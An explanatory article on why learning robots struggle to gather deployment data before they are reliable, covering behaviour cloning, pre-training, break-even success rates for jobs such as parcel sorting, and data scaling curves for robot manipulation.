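# The chicken-and-egg problem of deploying learning robots

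## Why learning robots get stuck before they are useful

A learning robot gets its behaviour from a model trained on examples or experience, whereas an ordinary factory robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. Learning robots improve with data, and the best place to get data is the job itself, where they encounter objects, rooms and accidents that nobody thought to set up in a laboratory. But customers will not take a robot until it does the job well enough to be worth having. An unreliable robot therefore gets little use, so it collects little of the data it needs to become reliable.

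Companies hope that deploying robots will improve them. A deployed robot does real work for a customer, as opposed to a test or a demonstration. That work produces data, the data improve the robots, and better robots get more work. The industry calls this deployment loop a data flywheel. Abhinav Gupta of Skild AI, a startup that builds general-purpose robot models, told The Next Web (2026) that "whoever has the deployment advantage will also get the data advantage". Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told the newsletter Understanding AI that the obstacle is a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots have to do some useful work before deployments can yield good data, but making them that useful probably takes a fair amount of data.

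Laundry is a good example. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots can do, reports that robots from the startup Physical Intelligence fold T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. In a load of ten T-shirts and ten pairs of jeans, about three items would come out wrong, and somebody would have to check all twenty to find them. The robot also takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. Few households would pay for that, so the robot stays in the laboratory, without the clothes from a thousand different households that it needs to practise on.

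The loop can start where the laundry is uniform. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. That work gave DYNA plenty of data about towels but none about jeans. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that folded the full range of ordinary clothes commercially.

Learning robots get stuck after their first success, which makes the problem easy to miss from outside. Skild AI needed a week to get its model to cook an egg, then two more months to make it cook different eggs reliably in different set-ups. The company points out that a clip from a robot with 5% accuracy can look just like a clip from one with 99%, because the developer can keep filming until an attempt works. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, makes the same complaint about demo videos and adds that the public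 has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

In robotics, a policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A common way to make one is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations by people. To record a demonstration, a person controls the robot directly, on site or from a distance, through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. Controlling the robot this way is called teleoperation.

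Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released the largest open collection of such recordings, with 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks. The demonstrations total 3,553 hours and average about a minute and a half each. Each example used to train their models has an input of three small images, one from a camera above the table and one from each of the robot's two grippers, along with 14 readings of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. The target output is the joint positions that the human operator produced over the next 30 steps, or one second.

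Training consists of guessing and correcting. The policy predicts the movement, a program measures how far the prediction lies from what the person did, and the program then adjusts the policy's parameters to shrink the difference. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives a simple form of the error for one moment $t$:

$$L = (\hat{a}_t - a_t)^2, \qquad \hat{a}_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $l$ the instruction, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\hat{a}_t$ the action it predicts and $a_t$ the action the person took. Many current systems replace the squared error with a method that learns a range of acceptable movements. A person might pick up a mug from the left or from the right, and the average of the two movements would send the gripper into the mug. With either method, training measures how closely the policy matches the person's movements, not whether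 the shirt gets folded.

The best-known weakness of learning from recordings of human operators is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in training and the situations the robot gets into. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to trusting such policies. If a small error leaves the gripper two centimetres from where any operator ever had it, the camera image resembles nothing in the training data. The next prediction is then worse, and the robot drifts further off. Skilled operators rarely make these mistakes, so their recordings contain few recoveries from them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to let the policy run and collect corrections in the situations it reaches, though even this does not guarantee that the examples cover every unfamiliar case. Some of the most valuable data can therefore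 be collected only after an unfinished robot has been put to work.

Training a robot on many demonstrations is not enough to make it useful for work. While choosing a design, Allshire and colleagues trained six versions of their model on 7,000 hours of recordings and gave each version 50 trials at three simple tasks. The best version for each task succeeded in about 74% of trials at throwing bottles into a bin, 35% at loading a dish rack, and 2% at turning mugs the right way up.

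Learning by trial and error, without demonstrations, works well for walking, which humanoid robots now routinely learn in simulation. Handling objects is harder, because a policy that starts from random movements may never succeed, which leaves no success to reinforce. In a 2017 experiment recounted by Understanding AI, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. With a reward only for finishing the job, the robot did not learn. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it took 50 hours of training and ended up with an awkward grip. After 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and hammered better. Practice helps a robot that is already somewhat competent, so the chicken-and-egg problem recurs on a smaller scale.

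### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Until recently, developers mostly trained a new policy for each task. The leading companies now start with a robot foundation model, a large model trained on a mixed dataset covering many tasks, in a stage called pre-training. They then adapt it to a particular robot and job by training it briefly on examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pre-trained model with single-task policies across 1,800 attempts on physical robots and 47,000 in simulation. Rivière and Denain report that the pre-trained model matched or beat the single-task policies on nearly all tasks.

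Pre-training can greatly increase a robot's success rate. In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist measured success on three jobs: servicing a robot vacuum cleaner, folding boxes and packing phones. A model with no pre-training averaged 19%. The company's earlier pre-trained model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and its successor, GEN-1, reached 99% with about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. Pre-training does not account for all of the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1, because GEN-1 also learns from its own attempts and uses other new techniques. Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach these rates.

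Pre-training changes the problem but doesn't remove it. The hour of robot data is cheap, but the model was first trained on half a million hours of recordings of people at work, which Generalist collected with wearable devices. The large dataset need not come from robots, let alone from robots with customers, but somebody still has to pay for it before the robot earns anything.

### Factory robots, text and cars

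Most factory robots do not have this problem because they do not learn. A FANUC robot arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, and a machine in a pharmaceutical plant moves vials between fixed positions. Engineers program the motions, so each robot is as useful on its first day as it will ever be. Pathak told Fortune (2026) that robotics "used to be driven more by human intelligence", meaning the programmers' intelligence.

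Decades of such automation have left little for a learning robot to train on. Ten thousand identical welds produce nearly identical records, and factories have had little reason to save them because no model was going to learn from them. The jobs that remain involve variation. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes packages that arrive in different positions, groceries of different shapes, and cables that bend differently each time. Developers need varied data to train robots for those jobs.

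Language models had an easier start because people had already written the text they trained on. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and a 2024 estimate put the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion. Text also needs no separate labels, because the model learns to predict the next word, whereas an ordinary video of someone folding a shirt does not include joint positions. The 3,553 hours that Allshire and colleagues released equal less than two years of one person's full-time work. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortfall in robot data the data gap. Skild AI writes in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026) that robotics has found no "Common Crawl", the public archive of web pages on which language models trained, and that teleoperation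 cannot easily make up for the lack because it works only where a robot already is.

Cars are useful while a person drives them, so Tesla could sell them before they were autonomous and gather driving data from their owners for years. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* (2025), a roboticist's blog post, argues that a car without autonomy still gets its owner to work, but a home robot that cannot do the chores is worthless. A person can steer a robot arm from a distance, but the customer then pays for both a person and a robot to do the work more slowly than the person could by hand.

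Tesla has no such advantage with its humanoid robot, Optimus. Musk said the company would need to build at least 10,000 of the robots, perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, and have them practise among themselves (Shaikh, 2026, *Elon Musk Touts 'Optimus Academy' To Train Robots*).

### Data or computing power

Robots might also lag because nobody has yet trained a large enough model, but companies that could have trained larger ones seem to have had no good way to use the extra computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the training computation of 26 models for robotic manipulation (the handling of objects), all tested on a physical robot. It fitted a trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest at the time of their release, and compared it with the same kind of line for the largest AI models of any sort. In August 2025, the leading manipulation models were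 training with about 1% of the computation used for the largest AI models. Many of them come from companies that also build those largest models and could have used more computation.

The evidence that a lack of data explains this gap is weaker. Epoch AI bases that explanation on correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, and it names the limits of robot hardware as a possible second cause. The 1% figure is also rough, since Epoch's 90% band for the robot trend allows a gap of anywhere from about 20-fold to 400-fold. The figure includes the computation used to train any language or vision model inside the robot's policy. If only robot-specific training is counted, the largest effort in the data used about $10^{23}$ operations, and the gap is about 2,000-fold. The gap could also be smaller than 1% suggests, because Epoch had to leave out Google's Gemini Robotics, whose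 total would have included the computation used to train the large Gemini model it is built on.

It is uncertain whether the figure still holds at the end of 2026, as there seems to be no newer estimate. The two trend lines ran nearly parallel from 2018 to 2025, with no sign that robots were catching up. But a few companies now have more data. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* carried the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", citing 270,000 hours of recordings and 10,000 more each week. That may be true of Generalist, which sent thousands of collection devices into homes, warehouses and workplaces, but few developers can afford to do the same. In October 2026, Potter still called the source of training data a key problem for the field.

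Computation matters once there is data to train on. In Generalist's experiments, the smaller models, with about a billion parameters, soon stopped improving during training, while models six or seven times larger kept improving. Allshire and colleagues also got better performance by training longer on the same recordings. The diagnosis of 2025 probably still holds for most developers, and it doesn't depend much on the exact percentage.

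### Three places to break the circle

Developers can also get data before any paying deployment. Such data, whatever its source, is called seed data, and finding it has become an industry. In May, the startup Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps, so that it could sell the recordings to robotics companies. Simulation is another source, but policies trained in simulation lose performance when they run on a physical robot, a problem called the sim-to-real gap.

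A developer can also use a more sample-efficient learner, one that needs less data to reach a given level of performance. GEN-1 is an example of how far this can go, at least for fine-tuning, where it uses one hour of data per task.

The remaining option is to deploy the robot before it is ready and have people step in when it fails. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* describes a hypothetical home robot that can load most of the dishes into the dishwasher but cannot fit the biggest pot in. A remote supervisor watching three to five such robots takes over, puts the pot in and hands back control. Roboticists call this an intervention, and the recording becomes a training example from a real kitchen, on a task the robot had just failed.

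## Choosing the first job and working out how good the robot must be

A robot that still makes mistakes can be worth deploying if its successful work earns enough to cover the cost of its failures and of the machine. Its break-even reliability is the success rate at which the work just covers those costs. That rate depends on the job as well as the robot, so a developer can lower it a lot by picking the job carefully, before training the robot any further.

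### Calculating break-even reliability

Suppose a robot makes $r$ attempts an hour and succeeds in a share $p$ of them. Each success is worth $v$ to the customer. Each failure earns nothing and costs $c$ to put right. The robot costs $K$ an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working hours. Its hourly profit is

$$r\,[\,pv - (1-p)\,c\,] - K$$

The robot pays when this is zero or more, which means

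$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c + K/r}{v + c}$$

Parcel sorting is one example, with made-up numbers. The customer values each correctly sorted parcel at 12 cents. The robot makes 300 attempts an hour and costs $12 an hour, or 4 cents an attempt. When it drops a parcel, a worker who earns $30 an hour might spend two minutes dealing with it, so the failure costs $1. The break-even success rate is then 1.04 divided by 1.12, or about 92.9%. A failure that takes ten minutes to fix costs $5 and raises the break-even rate to 98.4%. A failure that damages the goods or stops other people working might cost $20, and the robot then has to succeed 99.6% of the time to break even.

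| Cost of one failure | Break-even success rate | Failures the robot can afford | Break-even rate at twice the speed | Hourly profit at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 92.9% | 1 in 14 | 91.1% | $20.64 |
| $5 | 98.4% | 1 in 64 | 98.0% | $8.64 |
| $20 | 99.6% | 1 in 250 | 99.5% | −$36.36 |

Generalist said its GEN-1 model "crosses into production-level success rates" (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Whether a 99% success rate is good enough for production depends on what happens when the robot fails. At that rate, the same robot earns about $20 an hour in one job and loses $36 an hour in another.

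Doubling the robot's speed barely lowers the success rate it needs, and halving its running cost has exactly the same effect. Even a robot that cost nothing to run would need a 97.7% success rate on a job where a failure costs $5. Moving the original robot to a job where a failure costs $1 lowers the required rate to 92.9%. To get the same benefit from training, the developer would have to eliminate nearly four in five of the robot's failures.

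Speed matters mainly because the robot must reach a minimum rate to break even. If the robot costs $12 an hour and each parcel is worth 12 cents, it loses money at fewer than 100 attempts an hour, even if it never fails.

The cost of a failure is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If 99 failures in every 100 cost $1 and the other costs $500, the average is about $6, and the break-even rate rises from 92.9% to 98.7%. Looking only at typical failures would make this job seem much easier than it is.

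### What makes a good first job

A good first job has failures that are cheap and easy to see. A dropped parcel lies on the floor until somebody picks it up, whereas a parcel in the wrong bag may travel to the wrong city and back. Checking the robot's work can make failures cheaper. Suppose a worker or a scanner inspects every parcel for 2 cents each, and catching mistakes on the spot cuts the cost of a failure from $5 to $1. The break-even success rate then falls from 98.4% to 94.6%, even after paying for inspection.

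O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, compares folding cloth with sorting metal parts for a car factory. A robot that misses a corner of the cloth takes a second longer, but one that drops a bracket can halt its station and back up the line behind it. O'Shei advises developers to worry less about how many skills a robot has, because a production manager wants thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without a manual reset.

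In the robot's first job, the objects should vary while the setting stays the same. If the objects never varied, an engineer could program an ordinary machine to handle them. If the setting varied too, the robot would need experience of many more situations before it worked anywhere. Rivière and Denain attribute the success of warehouse picking to this combination, because the robots handle thousands of types of object, but the task is simple and the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot.

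The job should also tolerate slow work, since robots that handle objects are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot can work through a pile of towels overnight, but on a moving assembly line it would have to keep up with the line. Long hours make up for some of the lost speed. A machine with fixed costs of $60,000 a year costs $30 an hour if it works 2,000 hours and $10 an hour if it works 6,000, which is 20 hours a day for 300 days.

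Finally, somebody should be nearby to help the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows goods in warehouses, calls a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item. Helping takes a minute of somebody's time in a staffed building, but in an empty house it requires a visit or a remote operator, whose wages add to the hourly cost.

### Learning and conventional engineering

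Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to combine learning with older methods so that their robots are good enough to sell early. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data behind a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot recordings at the time held about one year of data. Generalist has since collected half a million hours, or about 57 years, but its recordings are of people rather than robots.

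Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video will fill the data gap soon. In simulation, for instance, small errors in friction and contact can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. That leaves data from robots doing useful work. General-purpose robots do not exist yet, so Goldberg would start with jobs where the objects vary but the task and setting barely change, then expand into related skills.

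Goldberg relies on "good old-fashioned engineering" to make the first robots good enough to sell. Inverse kinematics uses geometry to calculate the joint angles that will put the gripper at a given point. Motion planning finds a collision-free path there. A controller measures how far each motor has strayed from its target and corrects it. These methods need little or no training data, and engineers can test or replace each one separately. Engineers can then concentrate learning on what they do not know how to write down, such as where a suction cup will hold on a crumpled plastic bag.

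Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded in 2019 with four former members of his laboratory, built its parcel sorters this way. According to *The Art of Grasping*, the company's profile of Goldberg, the founders chose suction cups because most parcels are flat and smooth. They trained the grasping software on thousands of simulated attempts and made the simulated objects harder to handle than real ones. The job therefore did not require a humanlike hand or a large set of recordings from customers.

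Ambi's sorters work on their own, except that a few times an hour they drop a package and a person helps out. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and accumulated 22 years of robot data. That is about 500 packages per machine per hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of roughly 99.4%. This is above the table's threshold for a $5 failure, and picking up a dropped parcel probably costs less than that.

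Ambi has started to use the data. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes a model pre-trained on 20 million images from a fleet of more than 80 machines. After fine-tuning, it made 19% less error than Ambi's existing production models in judging depth from a pair of camera images, and 16% less in predicting whether a grasp would succeed. When the team pre-trained on public images instead, the depth error was 23% higher, which suggests that data from the job itself helped. Ambi measured these errors on stored images, so the number of dropped packages may have fallen by more or less than these percentages.

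The expansion that Goldberg predicts has begun, but only within warehouses. Ambi developed a machine that stacks packages, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the company was offering its picking and placing software for other makers' warehouse robots. Ambi's own robots still cannot do universal picking, the roboticists' term for handling an unpredictable range of shapes, sizes and textures.

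Other roboticists think robotics should rely mainly on data. At a 2025 conference in Atlanta, Goldberg moderated a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation", and *Science Robotics* published a summary that August. MIT CSAIL, where three of the six speakers work, gives its own account in *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus argued that physics-based models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. On this view, nobody can derive from first principles how to fold laundry or work safely beside a person. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, which engineers used to program by hand.

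Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of "systems that work, until they suddenly don't", and Billard pointed out that real-world robot data is scarce while the variety of tasks is endless. Animesh Garg favoured combining models with learning from data. He described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a model with some physics could anticipate.

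The two camps are closer than the motion suggests. Goldberg expects learned models to win in the end, and Tedrake thinks robots will probably need both. They disagree about which approach should lead in the meantime, and the answer probably depends on the job. In a parcel depot, the geometry of the arm and the conveyor is known, so learning it from examples would be wasteful, but nobody has an equally good model of a pair of jeans.

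Demonstrations alone have also gone further than some engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of some tough challenges for humanoids said that inserting a key had seemed to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did it with cameras and more demonstrations, but its success rate across the challenge tasks averaged around 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. Learned systems have since done much better on narrow factory jobs, which makes Goldberg's "safest bet" less clear-cut than it was in 2025. Still, Ambi's approach has a four-year commercial record, whereas the best factory figure covers six days.

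### Warehouses, factories and homes

Published success rates are easier to judge with the formula turned round. For a given success rate $p$, the most that a failure can cost before the robot loses money is

$$c_{\max} = \frac{v - K/r}{1 - p} - v$$

With the parcel numbers above, this gives about $1.90 at a 96% success rate, $7.90 at 99%, $80 at 99.9% and $800 at 99.99%. Real jobs differ in speed and value, so these amounts are only a rough guide.

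Warehouse picking is the furthest along. Rivière and Denain class it as "production deployment", the highest of their five levels. Based on interviews with roboticists, they put its reliability above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Their examples are machines built for one kind of work. Vulcan performs each operation at close to human speed, but in an area without people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes in GAP warehouses, apparently faster than a person.

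Humanoid robots are newer to warehouse work. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots into its warehouses over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, so it doesn't yet show that the robots are good enough for the work.

Success rates reported from factories can refer to very different tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported 96% for its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on Mercedes-Benz production lines. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an Apollo 2 humanoid at plants in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from a bulk bin and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. This is closer to warehouse picking than to assembly. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts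 it counted, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

At a 96% success rate, the robot gets one bracket in 25 wrong. With the parcel numbers, the robot would pay only if each mistake cost less than about $1.90. A mistake could plausibly cost that little if a worker checks the containers before they leave, but that is much less likely if nobody notices it until a car is waiting for the bracket.

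How quickly the robot improved may matter more to a developer than its 96% success rate. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training raised performance significantly and that little of it was lost when the robot moved to the real line. Broader tests of similar robots gave much lower results. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's July 2026 figures for an Apollo robot picking things up: 76% from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor. The newer model explains some of the difference, but the July tests also required a more general ability than sorting brackets does.

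The highest success rate comes from AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai. According to 董, in *机器人"ChatGPT时刻"最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环"三堵墙*, AgiBot's robots worked on a consumer electronics line in Nanchang for six days, more than ten hours a day, on a live stream. They completed nearly 65,000 operations with a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six or seven failures. At that rate, a robot could be worth deploying even if each failure cost hundreds of dollars. However, the figure is the company's own and covers one standardised process, and an operation may be only one step of a larger job.

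Assembly that requires precision and several steps is further behind. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and visibility poor. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each, which costs 9 cents at $12 an hour. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which suggests that a robot can be good enough if the factory has it repeat one accessible connection.

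Homes are the hardest case. In DeepMind's laboratory tests, Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked up pastries with tongs in every attempt, closed a toolbox in 93%, hung up a cardigan in 62% and folded trousers in 40%. The earlier model had scored zero on the last three tasks, so progress is fast, but a household would still notice a robot failing to fold trousers 60% of the time.

Household buyers might accept a slower and less reliable robot than a factory would. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000, since a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit costs that much in a little over two years. Slowness would matter little while the owner is out. But homes change constantly, and a robot that has to relearn its job whenever somebody buys new pans would not keep its laboratory success rate for long. Failures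 also range from a badly folded shirt to a broken possession, and the owner usually has to refold the shirt or replace what the robot broke.

### How developers and buyers misjudge the bar

A successful demonstration doesn't necessarily show that a robot is reliable enough for a job. If a robot succeeds $n$ times in a row, a common rule of thumb is that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. GEN-1's 86 T-shirts in a row therefore imply a success rate of at least about 96.5%. That is enough if a failure costs $1, but showing that the robot is reliable enough would take about 190 successes in a row if a failure costs $5, and about 750 if it costs $20.

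The rule also holds only if the test resembles the job. Rivière and Denain warn that many demonstrations appear to depend on controlled set-ups, a narrow range of objects and frequent resets by people. They single out a video from the humanoid robot company Figure because it ran for an hour without cuts. It showed a robot sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%. A buyer would learn more from testing the robot for a week at their own site and counting every failure and every time somebody helped it.

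Whether a robot makes money depends on its speed as well as its success rate. Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker. If a worker sorts 300 packages an hour, the robot sorts 75, and at 12 cents each it brings in no more than $9 an hour. If it costs $12 an hour to run, as assumed earlier, it would lose money even if it never failed. DYNA's napkin-folding robot has a similar problem despite a success rate of 99.4%. It folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, or about 35 an hour, which comes to 34 cents each at $12 an hour. Its real hourly cost may be much lower because it can run day and night.

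A developer can also choose a job so narrow that the robot is reliable but pointless. A customer will not pay more for a learning robot's work than the cheapest alternative costs. If a conventional machine can sort a parcel for 5 cents, then $v$ is 5 cents instead of 12, and the break-even rate for a $1 failure rises from 92.9% to 99.0%. If the machine does it for less than 4 cents, the robot in the example loses money even if it never fails. Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot that has learned a single task and cannot transfer the skill. The developer may lose money without even getting useful recordings.

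AgiBot's line may face this kind of competition, because fixed machines do best at standardised work. Their advantage depends largely on volume. A special-purpose machine that costs $200,000 to design and install adds 2 cents to each part over ten million parts, but 40 cents over half a million. Some people think factories have already divided their work between special machines and people, leaving few tasks that robots could take over if only their hands were better. Rivière and Denain counter with the example of smaller firms that make many different things in short runs and cannot justify a custom line. A robot that learned each new part from an hour of examples could be worth buying there, even if it were slower than a purpose-built machine.

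## Estimating the data needed: sample efficiency

A factory that makes many different parts in short runs needs a robot that can learn each new part from very little data. For a target success rate $s$, let $N(s)$ be the smallest amount of data with which a learner reaches $s$ on a specified task under specified test conditions. Of two learners, the one with the smaller $N(s)$ is more sample-efficient at that target. The ranking can depend on the target, because a learner that needs less data than another to reach 80% may need more to reach 99%.

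"Data" can mean examples of the new job (task data), the pre-training data, or the robot's own attempts when it learns by trial and error. A headline claim often covers only one of these.

Developers can often substitute one kind of data for another. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained one model design on different amounts of first-person video of people using their hands, then fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations and tested it on 50 simulated tabletop tasks. With 10 demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 34.5% of the time without the video, 44.2% after 500 hours of it and 50.1% after 5,000 hours. On tables and backgrounds it had never seen, a model with 5,000 hours of video and 5 demonstrations per task beat one with 50 demonstrations and no video. This tenfold saving in robot data depended on someone having already collected the video.

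When a robot learns from its own attempts, nobody has to steer it, but each attempt takes robot time, and somebody or something has to judge the result and reset the scene. Attempts also yield fewer failures to learn from as the robot improves. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time fails about ten times in 100 attempts, whereas one that succeeds 99.9% of the time needs about 10,000 attempts to fail ten times. Those 10,000 attempts take about 33 hours if each lasts 12 seconds, and 500 hours if each lasts three minutes.

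### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a robot's failure rate falls as its data grow. In many kinds of machine learning the curve roughly follows a power law:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the failure rate after $N$ examples, $A$ is a constant that depends on the task, and the slope $b$ sets how fast the failure rate falls. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of $k$ takes $k^{1/b}$ times as much data. If $b$ is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as much.

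The broadest evidence on $b$ for robots is already somewhat old. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers and fitted curves to the experiments that varied the amount of data. The average slope across 131 of them was 0.276. It was 0.389 on tasks the robot had trained on and 0.155 on unfamiliar ones. They concluded that robots improve faster with data than language models, whose slope is about 0.076, but the comparison is loose because the language slope is based on errors in predicting text and the robot slope on failed tasks.

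The slope also depends on how much precision the task requires. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation with the same learning method. In one task, pushing a square peg into a hole, the slope was 0.72 with 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 with 4 mm.

| Slope $b$ | Where it comes from | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to go from 90% to 99% success |
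|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | Unfamiliar tasks, average | 88 times as much | 2.8 million times |
| 0.19 | Peg with 4 mm of clearance | 38 times | 180,000 times |
| 0.276 | All experiments, average | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| 0.389 | Familiar tasks, average | 6 times | 370 times |
| 0.72 | Peg with 10 mm of clearance | 2.6 times | 24 times |

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time after 100 demonstrations of a minute and a half each. At the slope for familiar tasks, reaching 99% would take about 37,000 demonstrations, or 930 hours of operating the robot. At the average slope, it would take 420,000 demonstrations, or 10,500 hours. Few developers could collect that much data for one job, so they look for ways to reach the same success rate with fewer demonstrations.

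Better equipment can improve a robot's precision beyond what more data can achieve. Xu and colleagues estimated that, with unlimited data, the tightest clearance their standard system could reach was 2.35 mm, compared with 3.85 mm without the camera on the robot's wrist. Clearer demonstrations also helped. The standard demonstrations came from a computer script that made small corrections at the mouth of the hole, which made them harder for the policy to learn from. A script that went straight in failed about half the time at 5 mm, but training only on its successes lowered the limit to 1.27 mm. A developer whose robot has stopped improving may therefore gain more from another camera than from another thousand recordings.

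The table's last column extrapolates far beyond what anybody has measured. In the experiments that Sartor and Thompson collected, the largest dataset was typically only ten times the smallest, and the best success rate averaged 67%. Their curves also allow for a minimum failure rate that more data can't reduce. If there is one, reaching the target will take more data than the table suggests, or no amount will be enough.

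Robot studies also run too few trials to estimate the slope precisely, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns. At a slope of 0.276, doubling the data raises a robot's success rate from 80% to about 83.5%, and 50 trials of each version are too few to detect that difference reliably.

Nearly all of these curves describe training before deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps learning from its own work and then moves on to another task. A developer can use the curves to estimate how much data a first version needs, but they give only a hint of how quickly deployed robots would improve from the data they collect.

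### Why variety counts for more than repetition

Hours and demonstrations are crude measures of data, because a robot learns less from a hundred hours in one kitchen than from one hour in each of a hundred kitchens. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* with more than 15,000 trials on physical robots. They used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and positioning a computer mouse in 32 places, with a different object in each. They then trained policies on parts of this collection and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

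Failures fell roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects, with slopes from about 0.45 to 0.84, steeper than the average in the meta-analysis. Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping at about 50 per place, which was about 400 demonstrations with 8 places and about 1,600 with 32.

The researchers then used that recipe for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in places that were not in the training data. For the mouse task, the fitted curve implies that a score of 93% takes 32 places and a score of 99% would take 1,191. At 50 demonstrations per place, that is an increase from 1,600 demonstrations to about 60,000.

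The statistics of sampling suggest why repetition runs out. Suppose somebody estimates an average from $M$ places with $K$ measurements in each. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MK}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much places differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much measurements in the same place differ. More repetition shrinks only the second term. With 32 places, 50 measurements in each, and $\sigma_w^2$ ten times $\sigma_b^2$, doubling the repetitions cuts the error by 8%, and doubling the places halves it. Training a policy is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same thing happens: the fifty-first recording in a kitchen contains the same worktop and the same light as the first fifty.

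Repetitive data can even teach a policy the wrong cue. If every recording comes from one kitchen, the policy may learn to find the sink by the window above it, and then fail in a kitchen where the window is elsewhere.

Variety also matters in pre-training. Ma and colleagues chose smaller sets of video from the same 5,000 hours in two ways. A 100-hour set covered 2,288 tasks when chosen one way and only 62 when chosen the other. Success rose more steeply with hours in the second series, where variety grew along with the hours. Since both series end at the same 5,000 hours, the steeper rise mostly reflects lower success at the start. On unfamiliar backgrounds, the slopes imply that the narrow 100 hours gave a success rate roughly 8 points lower than the varied 100 hours.

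A drawback of starting with a job where the setting stays the same is that each further month at one site adds less to what the robot can do anywhere else. A company that folds towels for ten laundries probably learns more than one that folds ten times as many towels for a single laundry.

### Generalist's three models

Generalist's models are the best-known attempt to use pre-training to reduce the task data a robot needs. In November 2025, Generalist pre-trained versions of its GEN-0 model on different-sized parts of its 270,000 hours of recordings, fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of pre-training data. The company says this lets it estimate how much task data a given amount of pre-training can replace.

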